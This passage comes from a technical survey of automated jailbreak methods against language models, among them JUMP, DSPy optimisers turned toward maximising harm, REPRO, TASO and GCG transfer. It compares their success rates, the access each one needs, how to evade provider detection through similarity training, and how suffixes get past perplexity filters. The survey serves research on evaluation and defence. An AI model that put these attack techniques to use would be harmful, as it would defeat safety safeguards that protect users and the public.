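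At test time, JUMP computes the target's loss on the new request for all 50 templates, then tries them in order, starting with the lowest loss. "One try" therefore uses the most promising of 50 prompts, as ranked by the target's probabilities. This ranking requires at least grey-box access, and the one-try success rate can be much higher than that of any single template.

Hsu and colleagues also used BEAST to find one universal prompt. Judged by Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe replies, this single prompt succeeded on 6.7% of test requests to Llama-2-7B and 1.0% to Llama-3-8B. JUMP\*, the version of JUMP with no control on readability, reached 26.0% and 19.2% with one try. Under the refusal-phrase rule, however, the single prompt scored higher than JUMP\* on Llama-2-7B, at 43.3% compared with 27.9%. Many of the replies to the single prompt evidently avoided the stock refusals without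 being harmful.

The main comparison is with AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write a new suffix for each request, so only the model is universal. The table gives success rates according to Llama Guard.

| Target model | Method | Train, one try | Test, one try | Train, ten tries | Test, ten tries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvPrompter | 43.9% | 25.0% | 77.6% | 73.1% | 30 |
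| | JUMP\* | 69.2% | 77.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 514 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvPrompter | 63.1% | 60.6% | 89.4% | 95.2% | 70 |
| | JUMP\* | 70.2% | 71.2% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 428 |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvPrompter | 6.4% | 1.9% | 12.8% | 5.8% | 160 |
| | JUMP\* | 24.4% | 26.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% | 977 |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvPrompter | 18.6% | 4.8% | 42.9% | 26.0% | 116 |
| | JUMP\* | 22.8% | 19.2% | 41.3% | 39.4% | 494 |
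| Gemma-7B | AdvPrompter | 28.8% | 11.5% | 53.2% | 36.5% | 33 |
| | JUMP\* | 40.1% | 35.6% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 371 |

JUMP\* does best on test requests in every comparison except ten tries on Mistral. It also does about as well on test requests as on training requests, whereas AdvPrompter's one-try success rate falls by between two fifths and three quarters on every model except Mistral. JUMP\*'s stability probably comes partly from the ranking step, which uses the target's probabilities on each test request. However, its prompts have between 4 and 17 times the perplexity of AdvPrompter's and are close to gibberish, even though the method searches for readable text.

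### How much the seed text contributes

To make the prompts more readable, the full version of JUMP filters the proposals before calculating the loss, sampling them with probability proportional to $\exp\!\big(1/(T\cdot\text{perplexity})\big)$. A smaller $T$ favours natural text more strongly. Hsu and colleagues then tried starting from hand-written templates, first one of AutoDAN's and then, in a version they call JUMP++, their own. All the filtered versions in this table use the strictest setting, and the success rates are for test requests, as judged by Llama Guard.

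| Target model | Version | Perplexity | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No filter (JUMP\*) | 977 | 26.0% | 47.1% |
| | Filter | 107 | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| | Filter, AutoDAN seed | 128 | 11.5% | 23.1% |
| | Filter, own seeds (JUMP++) | 119 | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | No filter (JUMP\*) | 494 | 19.2% | 39.4% |
| | Filter | 85 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Filter, AutoDAN seed | 136 | 28.8% | 49.0% |
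| | Filter, own seeds (JUMP++) | 82 | 24.0% | 64.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, the filtered search found no working prompt until it had a hand-written template to build on. Readability may not explain the whole drop in success. With the loosest filter, the prompts had a higher perplexity than the unfiltered ones (697) but still succeeded on only 17.3% of requests within ten tries. The filter also leaves fewer proposals to choose from, and results may vary considerably between runs.

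JUMP++ beat AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer on both Llama models. With ten tries on Llama-2-7B, its success rate was 50.0%, compared with 27.9% for each of the others. To separate the effect of the search from that of the seeds, Hsu and colleagues ran all three methods from each of three sets of seeds. All three tended to do best from JUMP++'s hand-written seeds. With the same seeds, JUMP++ still beat AutoDAN in most cases and GPTFuzzer on Llama-3-8B, but GPTFuzzer did better on Llama-2-7B. Some of JUMP++'s original lead therefore came from its better hand-written seeds rather than its algorithm.

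The best seeds also depend on the target. Hsu and colleagues optimised JUMP++ prompts on Llama-3-8B and tested them on OpenAI's models, allowing ten tries. Prompts optimised from the researchers' own seeds succeeded on 15.4% of requests to GPT-4o and 8.7% to GPT-4. With AutoDAN's seeds, the same search reached 82.7% on GPT-4o and 51.9% on GPT-4. The optimiser mattered about as much on GPT-4, where AutoDAN's own search reached 9.6% from the same seeds.

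FAR.AI's July tests left out the editing step. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built prompts from 67 known techniques without adapting them to a model's replies. They called a prompt universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against these two models, people who know which techniques to combine hardly need an optimiser. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted both the random and the expert-chosen combinations, but the tests excluded iterative search, so they don't show whether an optimiser would have succeeded.

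### Turning general prompt optimisers against safety training

Developers routinely use software to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. They supply example inputs and a way to score the outputs, and the software rewrites the prompt to raise the score. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru et al., 2026) uses the same software but replaces the score with a measure of harm.

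They used three optimisers from DSPy, a framework for building applications on language models:

- **MIPROv2** searches over instructions and worked examples together. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes it as a form of Bayesian optimisation: it fits a cheap statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to decide which combinations to test next.
- **GEPA** has a language model reflect in words on earlier attempts and rewrite the instructions accordingly. It keeps a varied group of candidates instead of only the one with the best average.
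- **SIMBA** works on small batches, in this study 16 requests at a time for at most four steps.

The optimisers searched for the system prompt with the highest average danger score over 150 training requests, half from each of two public test sets. GPT-5.1 judged each reply, scoring it from 0 (a clear refusal) to 1 (detailed help with causing harm). The search started from a single line telling the model always to answer the question. An attacker can change the system prompt only in some settings. The table gives the mean danger score for each target.

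| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the score on every model. The increase on Qwen 3 8B, from 0.090 to as much as 0.792, is too large to be explained by noise in the judge's scores. Gemini's score rose least, mainly because the starting prompt already produced a score of 0.645. This was the highest baseline in the table, although the paper describes the proprietary models as safer to begin with.

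The ranking of the optimisers is much less certain. The paper's text puts GEPA above MIPROv2 for every model, but its results show the opposite for Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The optimisers also ran with different presets, "medium" for MIPROv2 and "light" for GEPA, so their budgets probably differed. The experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the ranking would vary between runs.

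A mean danger score is also different from a success rate. Claude's score of 0.347 could mean that about a third of its replies were fully harmful or that all of them were borderline, and those outcomes have very different consequences.

It is also unclear how well the prompts work on new requests, because Shamsi and colleagues mention a training set of 150 requests and an evaluation set but never state that the two are separate. The same judge, GPT-5.1, guided the search and produced the final scores, so an optimiser could gain by finding replies that the judge overrates. The researchers read 25 scored replies and agreed with the judge, which is reassuring, but 25 is too few to rule this out.

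### One shared attack for a whole test set

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) adapts ideas from these optimisers to an attack that uses only the text of the target's replies. The search keeps a population of 24 prompts. In each generation, a small attacker model (Mistral-7B, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card) rewrites the best prompts and merges useful elements from two or three parent prompts. It also criticises its own drafts to remove weak candidates before they use up calls to the target. The three best prompts always carry over to the next generation.

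The attacker model doesn't choose freely how to rewrite a prompt. REPRO has a library of rewriting strategies, initially 37 and later 58, and gives each strategy $i$ a weight:

$$w_i=0.4\,\hat{p}_i\,(1+\bar{c}_i)+0.4\,\rho_i+0.2\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_i}}.$$

The first term favours strategies that have worked before, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the estimated success rate and $\bar{c}_i$ is the average score. The second, $\rho_i$, measures how well the strategy fits an analysis of recent refusals. The last gives a larger bonus to strategies with fewer trials, where $N_i$ is the strategy's number of trials and $N$ is the total. After 100 trials, a strategy tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.06 and one tried twice gets 0.30, so a few early failures don't eliminate a strategy.

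The main result is 100% success on all 36 target models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a new search for each request. In the runs with complete logs, the median request took 24 calls to the target, which is the size of the first population, so more than half the requests needed no evolution. The first population usually included up to eight prompts that had worked on earlier requests, so the call count reflects the strength of those starting prompts as well as the strength of the search.

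An ablation on 50 requests gives a better idea of what the components add, because it started without those saved prompts. The full system's success rate was 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 98% on Llama-3.3-70B. Without merging, it fell to 90% on both. With strategies chosen at random, it fell to 88% on GPT-4o-mini and 90% on Llama-3.3-70B. Removing the analysis of refusals made no difference on GPT-4o-mini and lowered success by 4 points on Llama-3.3-70B. Each version ran once, and no comparison was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The components may help with the hardest requests, but the attack mostly works without any one of them.

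In a separate experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for one prompt that works on a whole test set, scoring every candidate on all 50 requests of an AdvBench subset. For each of three target models, the search found a prompt that succeeded on all 50 requests. This took 26 generations on Qwen3-8B, 89 on GPT-4o-mini and 193 on Llama-3.1-8B. With 18 prompts in the population and 15 new ones per generation, the Llama search would have taken roughly 145,000 calls to the target, close to the most that Lapid's genetic search used in 2023.

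The optimisation used these same 50 requests, so Alotaibi and Ahmed do not call the prompts universal. They report a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100% for each result. That interval would be appropriate for a prompt chosen without reference to the 50 requests, but here the search continued until it found one that fitted them. Success on new requests could be well below 92.9%.

They also warn that the per-request 100% does not prove REPRO beats other methods. A search that stops only when the judge accepts a reply will reach 100% given enough time, whereas several rival methods stop after a fixed number of calls. All the rival figures come from earlier papers with different judges, budgets and model versions. The 36 results are also not independent, because REPRO carries strategies and successful prompts over from one target to the next.

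Alotaibi and Ahmed's most serious concern is the judge, Qwen3-8B, because its verdicts both end the search and determine the reported success rate. If it wrongly accepts a reply, the search stops and the reply counts as a success. They therefore had GPT-4 and a larger Mistral model judge 365 saved replies again. They report that Qwen was the strictest of the three, and that another judge would have raised the success rate.

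As labelled, the paper's table of disagreements shows the opposite, with 54 replies that Qwen counted as successes and GPT-4 as refusals, and only 6 the other way round. Qwen accepted 237 of the 365 replies, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. If the labels are right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the replies that Qwen accepted, and the reported 100% is too high. Either the table or the text must be wrong, so this check can't show whether the judge was too lenient.

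### Alternating between template and suffix

TASO, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines suffix optimisation with prompt optimisation. It first optimises a suffix with the template fixed. If the attack fails, it samples several replies, and an attacker model describes how each one avoided answering. TASO turns each description into a rule against that behaviour, adds the rules to the template and starts a new suffix search. It repeats this up to ten times, allowing more suffix steps each time.

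Wang and colleagues removed each half in turn and measured success on 50 requests per model.

| Target model | Template search only | Suffix search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 78% | 90% |
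| Qwen-7B | 74% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 86% | 78% | 90% |

The combination did best on eight of the nine models, by a wide margin on Llama-3-8B and by one to four requests on several others. On Llama-3.1-70B, the suffix search alone did better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the suffix matters more on most models, but the two searches had very unequal budgets. On the Llama models, the template search stopped after 45 calls to the target, while the suffix search could use up to 50,000. The template search's zeros show that 45 calls were too few for it, not that readable text can't work on Llama.

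The template helps the suffix. On Llama-2-70B, it made the desired first word about seven times more probable before the suffix search began. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of agreeing replies that were actually harmful from 70% to 88%. The second result supports Wang's account of the template as the part that improves what follows the opening, but the first shows that the template influences the opening too.

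Optimising the readable prompt first and the suffix second worked much less well. Wang and colleagues took finished prompts from four readable-prompt methods, including PAIR and AutoDAN, and ran a suffix search on each. Success on Llama-2-7B was between 26% and 36%. The same search reached 70% on TASO's plain starting template, so a prompt optimised to work alone can be a worse base for a suffix than a simple hand-written one.

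TASO runs separately for each request, and some of the rules it generates mention the request's subject, so its templates would need changes before they could serve as universal prompts. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a framework for optimising text, includes a test closer to a universal hybrid. A fixed, meaningless suffix worked on 2% of requests alone and on 72% inside the hand-written template from Andriushchenko's group. Optimising the suffix on a single request added at most about 6 points to the template's average. When the search used several requests, two of the template-based variants did worse than the template with the meaningless suffix. *TROPT* attributes this to the template leaving little room for improvement, but the template with the meaningless suffix still failed on 28% of requests, and the optimised suffixes recovered at most about a fifth of those.

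## What each method assumes about the target

Each search method needs a particular kind of access to the model it attacks. GCG needs gradients, a genetic search needs thousands of replies, and system-prompt optimisation needs control of text that most users can't edit. Without that access, an attack can fail even when the model's safety training is weak.

The table compares five representative methods. GCG, from Zou and colleagues, appears twice because an attacker can optimise a suffix either on the target itself or on other models before transferring it to the target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the table's example of attacker-model search. An attacker model writes a prompt for one request, then revises it using the target's reply and a judge's score. The other rows describe the random search of Andriushchenko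 and colleagues, the genetic search of Lapid and colleagues and the system-prompt optimisers that Shamsi and colleagues tested. "Text box" means that the attacker only has to send an ordinary message.

| Method | Access during the search | Access at use | Text the attacker controls | Calls to the target | Hand-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, direct | Weights and gradients of the target | Text box | End of the user's message | About 256,000 for one request, up to 6.4 million for 25 | An agreeing opening for each training request |
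| GCG, transferred | Weights and gradients of other models | Text box | End of the user's message | None during the search, then one per request | An agreeing opening for each training request |
| Random search on token probabilities | Probability of the reply's first token | Text box, after a new search for each request | User's message, sometimes also the system prompt | Up to 10,000 per run, with up to ten restarts | A long template, rewritten for some models |
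| Genetic search | Text of replies | Text box | End of the user's message | 50,000 to 150,000 | A desired reply for comparison |
| Attacker-model search | Text of replies | Text box, after a new search for each request | The whole user's message | At most 90 per request | Instructions and examples for the attacker model |
| System-prompt optimisation | Text of replies | Control of the system prompt | System prompt | No total reported | A one-line starting prompt |

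The call counts measure different things. For GCG, a call means computing the loss of one candidate suffix on one request, so 500 steps with 512 candidates each make 256,000 calls. The attacker runs these on their own copy of the model, where no provider can see them. For PAIR, a call means a complete reply, and the limit of 90 comes from 30 parallel conversations with up to three attempts each.

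Wu and colleagues compared the requirements of 21 attacks. Eight need gradients, and two more need token probabilities. Six need an attacker model, and nine need a ready-made template. Their own method, ECHO, needs none of these, but it relies on a scoring model built from 29,744 graded replies, and its standard settings allow about 930 calls to the target per request.

### Finding a prompt and using it

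An attacker can use a universal prompt with less access than it took to find it. Zou's group needed the weights of Vicuna and Guanaco to optimise their suffixes, but could test them on GPT-4 just by sending it prompts.

Labelling an entire attack white-box or black-box hides this difference. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, classifies universal, transferable optimised suffixes as white-box attacks. That is correct for the search, but the developer of a closed model might conclude that keeping the weights secret prevents such attacks, when it only prevents attackers from running the search on that model.

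A change to a provider's interface can stop a search without affecting prompts that attackers have already found. Andriushchenko's group describe two earlier attacks on OpenAI models that relied on a setting that made chosen tokens more or less likely. Both attacks stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting so it no longer affected the reported probabilities. A suffix from an earlier search would not have needed the setting, so this change alone would not have blocked it.

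PAIR and random search gain less from this separation because they run a new search for every request. An attacker using either method needs search-time access for as long as they want to make new requests.

### The exact chat format

Chat software surrounds the user's message with a system prompt and markers that show where each turn begins and ends, then converts everything into tokens. GCG computes its loss and gradients for one exact sequence of tokens, so the suffix and the text around it both have to match what the model receives in the real service.

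Hosted services make this sequence hard to reproduce because, as *AdversariaLLM* explains, their interfaces accept a list of messages but hide how the software joins and tokenises them. Some chat formats also insert the current date, so the same test can produce different results on different days. The toolbox therefore saves every token the model received, including the system prompt and the markers.

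The system prompt can change the result too. A model trained to resist attacks with one system prompt might be less robust with another. Andriushchenko's group tested the Llama models with the developer's safety prompt, which makes them harder to attack, so a success rate measured without that prompt would be for an easier target.

Matching the target's tokeniser exactly matters more during the search than for the finished suffix. A mismatch makes the gradient inaccurate and success less certain, but the suffix can still work. Zou's suffixes transferred to some models that split the same text into completely different tokens.

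Methods that work from replies avoid most of this problem. They send ordinary text through the service's interface, so their scores reflect its hidden format. Lapid's genetic search is a partial exception because it draws tokens from the target's vocabulary, but the attacker could probably use another model's vocabulary, since the score depends only on the reply.

### A source model that resembles the target

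A transferred suffix needs no access to the target during the search, but it requires a source model with similar weaknesses. Angell and colleagues measured resemblance using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of prompt-neighbour pairs for two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

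The test covered all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, with 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 requests. For highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar pairs, some predictions were good and others poor. A similar source model is therefore a safe choice for an attacker, but a dissimilar one may also work.

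An attacker can also make a source model more similar to the target. Angell's group trained source models to imitate a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. GCG suffixes optimised on the altered models transferred better than suffixes optimised on the originals. This adds thousands of calls to the target, but none contains a harmful request, so a provider that looks only for such requests would not notice them.

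Zou's group found that their suffixes worked better on GPT models than on Claude, and they similarly suggest that this may be because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT conversations.

Resemblance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is less strongly safety-trained, than suffixes optimised on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

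### Replies that differ from each other

A search that sees only text learns by comparing replies, so it learns nothing while every candidate receives the same refusal.

Suppose each of $n$ candidates has an independent probability $p$ of getting anything other than the standard refusal. The probability that a round produces at least one such reply is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 24 candidates and a 0.1% chance of success each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.4%. The search would typically need around 1,000 calls to get any information to guide it, and a smarter method of editing the prompts couldn't help before then. Lapid's score has the same weakness, since identical refusals are equally similar to the desired reply.

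Token probabilities avoid this problem because they can change while the model still refuses. GCG and random search could both detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% in the probability that the response opens by agreeing.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this account, based on running 11 attacks on the same 200 requests with at most 100 calls to the target per request. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo use the target's replies to choose or revise prompts. Best-of-N makes random changes until one works, and CodeAttack tries eight fixed templates.

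| Attack | Adapts to replies | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss (two sizes) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 79.5% | 41.0%, 30.5% | 78.5% |
| TAP | Yes | 91.5% | 58.0%, 22.5% | 85.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes | 92.0% | 38.5%, 16.0% | 72.5% |
| Best-of-N | No | 96.0% | 92.0%, 71.0% | 54.5% |
| CodeAttack | No | 95.5% | 89.5%, 83.5% | 89.0% |

The three attacks that adapt to the target's replies did much worse on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models than on Llama, while the other two did only somewhat worse. He et al. suggest that gpt-oss words its refusals so uniformly that AutoDAN-Turbo learns little from them.

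They didn't test this explanation, and the attacks differ in many other ways. gpt-oss may simply find the kind of prompt that PAIR and TAP write easy to recognise. A direct test would keep the attack and the target the same but replace every refusal with one fixed sentence. If success fell sharply, the attack must have been learning from differences between refusals.

### Hand-written text and a willing attacker model

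Automated attacks still require varying amounts of human work. GCG needs little more than an agreeing opening for each training request. PAIR needs three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on logical appeals, appeals to authority and role play, plus examples of possible replies and improvements. Andriushchenko's group had to adapt their template for GPT-4o. An evaluator who runs only the original template on a new model might therefore measure how well that template suits the model and miss what a person could achieve by adapting it.

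Developers can also train against published templates or block them. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of hand-crafted attacks, but it also applies to an optimised universal prompt once it is public.

Attacker-model methods also assume that the attacker model will write jailbreaks, which its own safety training may prevent. If it refuses, the success rate falls even though the target is no safer. Chao's group used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker in their main experiments.

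### What the access labels leave out

System-prompt optimisation needs no weights or token probabilities, and Shamsi's group describe it as black-box. But the attacker must be able to write the system prompt, as a developer can when building an application on someone else's model. An ordinary user of a finished chat service can't. In Mia and colleagues' survey, a black-box adversary can control user input and outside content but can't modify trusted system prompts, so Shamsi's attack wouldn't count as black-box there.

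All of Shamsi's danger scores, including the baseline, depend on a system prompt that the attacker wrote, so they apply to a malicious developer or someone who has gained a developer's access. A user could paste the same text into a message, but that would be a different attack and would need its own test.

Other interfaces let the caller write the beginning of the reply. Andriushchenko's group couldn't run their random search on Claude models because the interface didn't report token probabilities, so they wrote an agreeing opening to the reply instead. Combined with a system prompt, this achieved a 100% success rate on five models from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judged by GPT-4, although about 20% of GPT-4's positive verdicts for Claude 2.1 were wrong. The attackers saw only text, but they didn't need a search because they could write the system prompt and the start of the reply,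 which a chat user can't do.

More access to the model's internals doesn't always produce a stronger attack. Wu's group tested ECHO with two different scores guiding the search and changed nothing else. The search succeeded on 8% of requests when the score was the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing, which requires access to token probabilities. It succeeded on 59% when the score was the harmfulness of the reply, which requires only the text.

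A useful description of an attack would state which model the attacker searched on, what they could see, which parts of the conversation they could write and what they needed to use the result. "Black-box" may describe PAIR, Shamsi's system-prompt optimisation and the attack on Claude, but a chat user could run only PAIR.

### From a bare model to a deployed system

In many jailbreak studies, researchers attack a bare model by loading its weights, sending a prompt and reading the reply. AdversariaLLM currently treats any defence as part of the model. A commercial service may also check the user's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. He et al., citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also list quotas, rate limits and abuse detection, which can lead to warnings, restricted access or a suspended account.

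An attack on such a service has to pass several stages. Let $I$ mean that the prompt passes the input check, $H$ that the model gives a harmful answer, and $O$ that this answer passes the output check. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(I)\,\Pr(H\mid I)\,\Pr(O\mid I,H).$$

A test on a bare model measures $\Pr(H)$, which isn't one of these three terms. Suppose 80 out of 100 prompts work on the bare model, the input check lets through 25 of the 100, and the output check lets through half of the harmful replies. The overall success rate is 12.5% if all 25 of those prompts work on the bare model, but only 2.5% if they include all 20 that don't. An evaluator can't tell from the separate rates which figure is closer to the truth, so they have to test the whole system.

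A universal prompt is particularly exposed to the input check because every attack contains the same text. A check that recognises this text, or rejects it for looking unnatural, can block every attack at once. With per-request attacks, blocking one prompt may leave the others working.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks with input and output filters in place. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, and the paper concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. This is good evidence that success rates measured without filters can be too high, but it doesn't mean any particular service is safe. A provider may not use the filter that detects a given attack, and a stricter filter may also block harmless messages. An attacker who knows about a filter can also try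 to get past it during the search.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly between open and hosted models. He's group tested two attacks on both kinds of model, with up to 20 calls per request. CodeAttack, which uses fixed templates, succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to the two gpt-oss models, but on only 33% with GPT-5 and 11% each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReCode, the group's own attack, rewrites each request, and its success rate fell less, from 96% and 98% on the gpt-oss models to 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high success rate on an open model is therefore weak evidence by itself that an attack will work on a hosted one, and a hosted model that resists fixed templates may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

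These comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate checks, because the hosted models also have different weights and training. ECHO's results have the same limitation. Its prompts succeeded on between 75% and 89% of requests to the five open models on which Wu's group optimised them, but on 10% when transferred to GPT-5.4. Transfer alone might explain most of that drop.

Rate limits and action against accounts mainly affect the search. A genetic search that sends 50,000 harmful requests from one account would be slow and conspicuous. An attacker who optimises a suffix on open models sends nothing to the provider until the suffix is ready, and may then need only one call per request. An output check can also hinder the search. If the service replaces every blocked reply with the same notice, a text-only search loses the differences between replies that it learns from.

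Some deployed systems are agents, which are models that plan tasks and use software tools. They also read web pages, stored memories and messages from other agents, any of which could contain an attacker's text. Mia's group found that filtering an agent's final reply could hide unsafe behaviour in its planning, memory or use of tools. An evaluator who judged only the reply would count the attack as a failure, even if the agent had already done something harmful.

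## Comparing both under a limit on unnatural text

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which a service can block with a perplexity filter that rejects messages too improbable as text. A success rate measured without such a filter may therefore overstate what suffix optimisation can do in practice. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks on ten open models to test whether suffix attacks keep their lead when every attack has to stay under the same perplexity limit. The suffix attacks stayed ahead, but the limit was loose, and the winning attack also used a long hand-written template.

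### How the limit works

The filter uses an N-gram model, which estimates how probable a token is by counting how often it follows the $N-1$ tokens before it. Boreiko and colleagues set $N$ to 2 and counted pairs of tokens in a trillion tokens of text. Let $C(a)$ be the number of times token $a$ appears, $C(a,b)$ the number of times $b$ comes directly after it, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, here 32,000. Then

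$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+|V|}.$$

The added 1 gives pairs that never occur in the data a small probability instead of zero. The perplexity of $W$ tokens in a row is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_W)=\left(\prod_{i=2}^{W}\frac{1}{P(x_i\mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-1}}.$$

Take the phrase "the green kettle hums", treat each word as one token, and suppose the counts are as follows (they are invented):

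| Pair | Count of the first token | Count of the pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the green | 40 billion | 40 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| green kettle | 99,968,000 | 1,999 | 1 in 50,000 |
| kettle hums | 3,968,000 | 399 | 1 in 10,000 |

The perplexity is the cube root of 1,000 × 50,000 × 10,000, or about 7,900. Swapping the last two words creates the pairs "green hums" and "hums kettle". If neither pair occurs in the data, and "hums" appears 968,000 times, their probabilities are 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 million, and the perplexity rises to about 464,000.

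The filter calculates this score for every run of eight tokens and rejects a message if any run scores above 38,276. This threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

Scoring short windows stops an attacker from hiding gibberish in a long message. Suppose a message has 100 ordinary pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, followed by 19 gibberish pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 4,400 because the ordinary text brings the average down, while a window containing only gibberish has a perplexity of 10 million.

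Pairs suit a corpus of this size. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible pairs, so a trillion-token corpus provides roughly a thousand observations per pair on average. There are about 33 trillion possible triples, more than the corpus has tokens, so a three-token model would have no data on many sensible sequences.

The threshold is loose enough to accept some text with a perplexity above 32,000, the score that any text would get from a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens at every step. The filter still blocks strings made entirely of unseen pairs, because a token appears about 31 million times on average, and an unseen pair that starts with such a token has a probability of about 1 in 31 million. But a window with six pairs at 1 in 1,000 and one at 1 in 100 million scores only about 5,200 and passes easily, so text can satisfy the limit and still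 look strange to a reader.

Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model the same fixed system prompt, which told it to respond safely, so no attack could benefit from a weak default prompt or a custom one.

### Why count pairs instead of using a language model

Most perplexity filters use a neural language model, which takes all the preceding text into account and measures fluency much better than a table of pair counts. But the limit then depends on the model doing the scoring, whereas the table sets the same limit for every target. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used each of five target models to measure the perplexity of its own input. The share of ordinary instructions that passed the windowed filter ranged from 84% with Guanaco to 98% with ChatGLM. An attack would face different limits on those two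 models, so its success rates on them would be hard to compare.

Counts are also easy to interpret, because an evaluator can see which pairs caused the filter to reject a message and how often they occur in the data. Boreiko and colleagues used the counts to examine successful attacks and found that they rely on infrequent pairs. Some never occur in the corpus, and others are rare and typical of particular sources, such as Reddit or computer code. This supports the view that the limit removes the most extreme gibberish but doesn't require natural writing.

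The drawback of a two-token model is that it scores each token using only the one before it. A string of common pairs can therefore score well even if it means nothing, like "at the end of the day of the week of the end". A neural filter would be more likely to flag it. The two kinds of score are also on different scales, so the threshold of 38,276 here can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1,000 that some neural filters use.

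### Why each attack had to be optimised again

Jain and colleagues first ran finished GCG suffixes, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, through their filters. The windowed filter caught all of them, and the basic filter, which scores the whole message at once, missed only 1% on one of the five models. These suffixes failed because GCG's search had no reason to avoid improbable tokens, so the test shows little about whether a suffix can both pass the filter and work.

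Jain et al. then added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. At the highest perplexity weight that left the attack effective, almost all suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped, with 52% of suffixes succeeding as jailbreaks and 32% passing the windowed filter, though these separate rates don't show how many did both. Jain et al. concluded that the optimisers of the time struggled to find suffixes that both jailbroke the model and had low perplexity.

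Later work shows that testing defences only with unadapted attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

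Using unadapted attacks also biases the comparison, because readable prompts pass a perplexity filter without any extra work. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models. In 3,000 records, a perplexity filter detected none of them, even though nobody had written them with the filter in mind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same division for prompt injection. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. Running both families unchanged would therefore mostly measure which one the filter was designed to catch.

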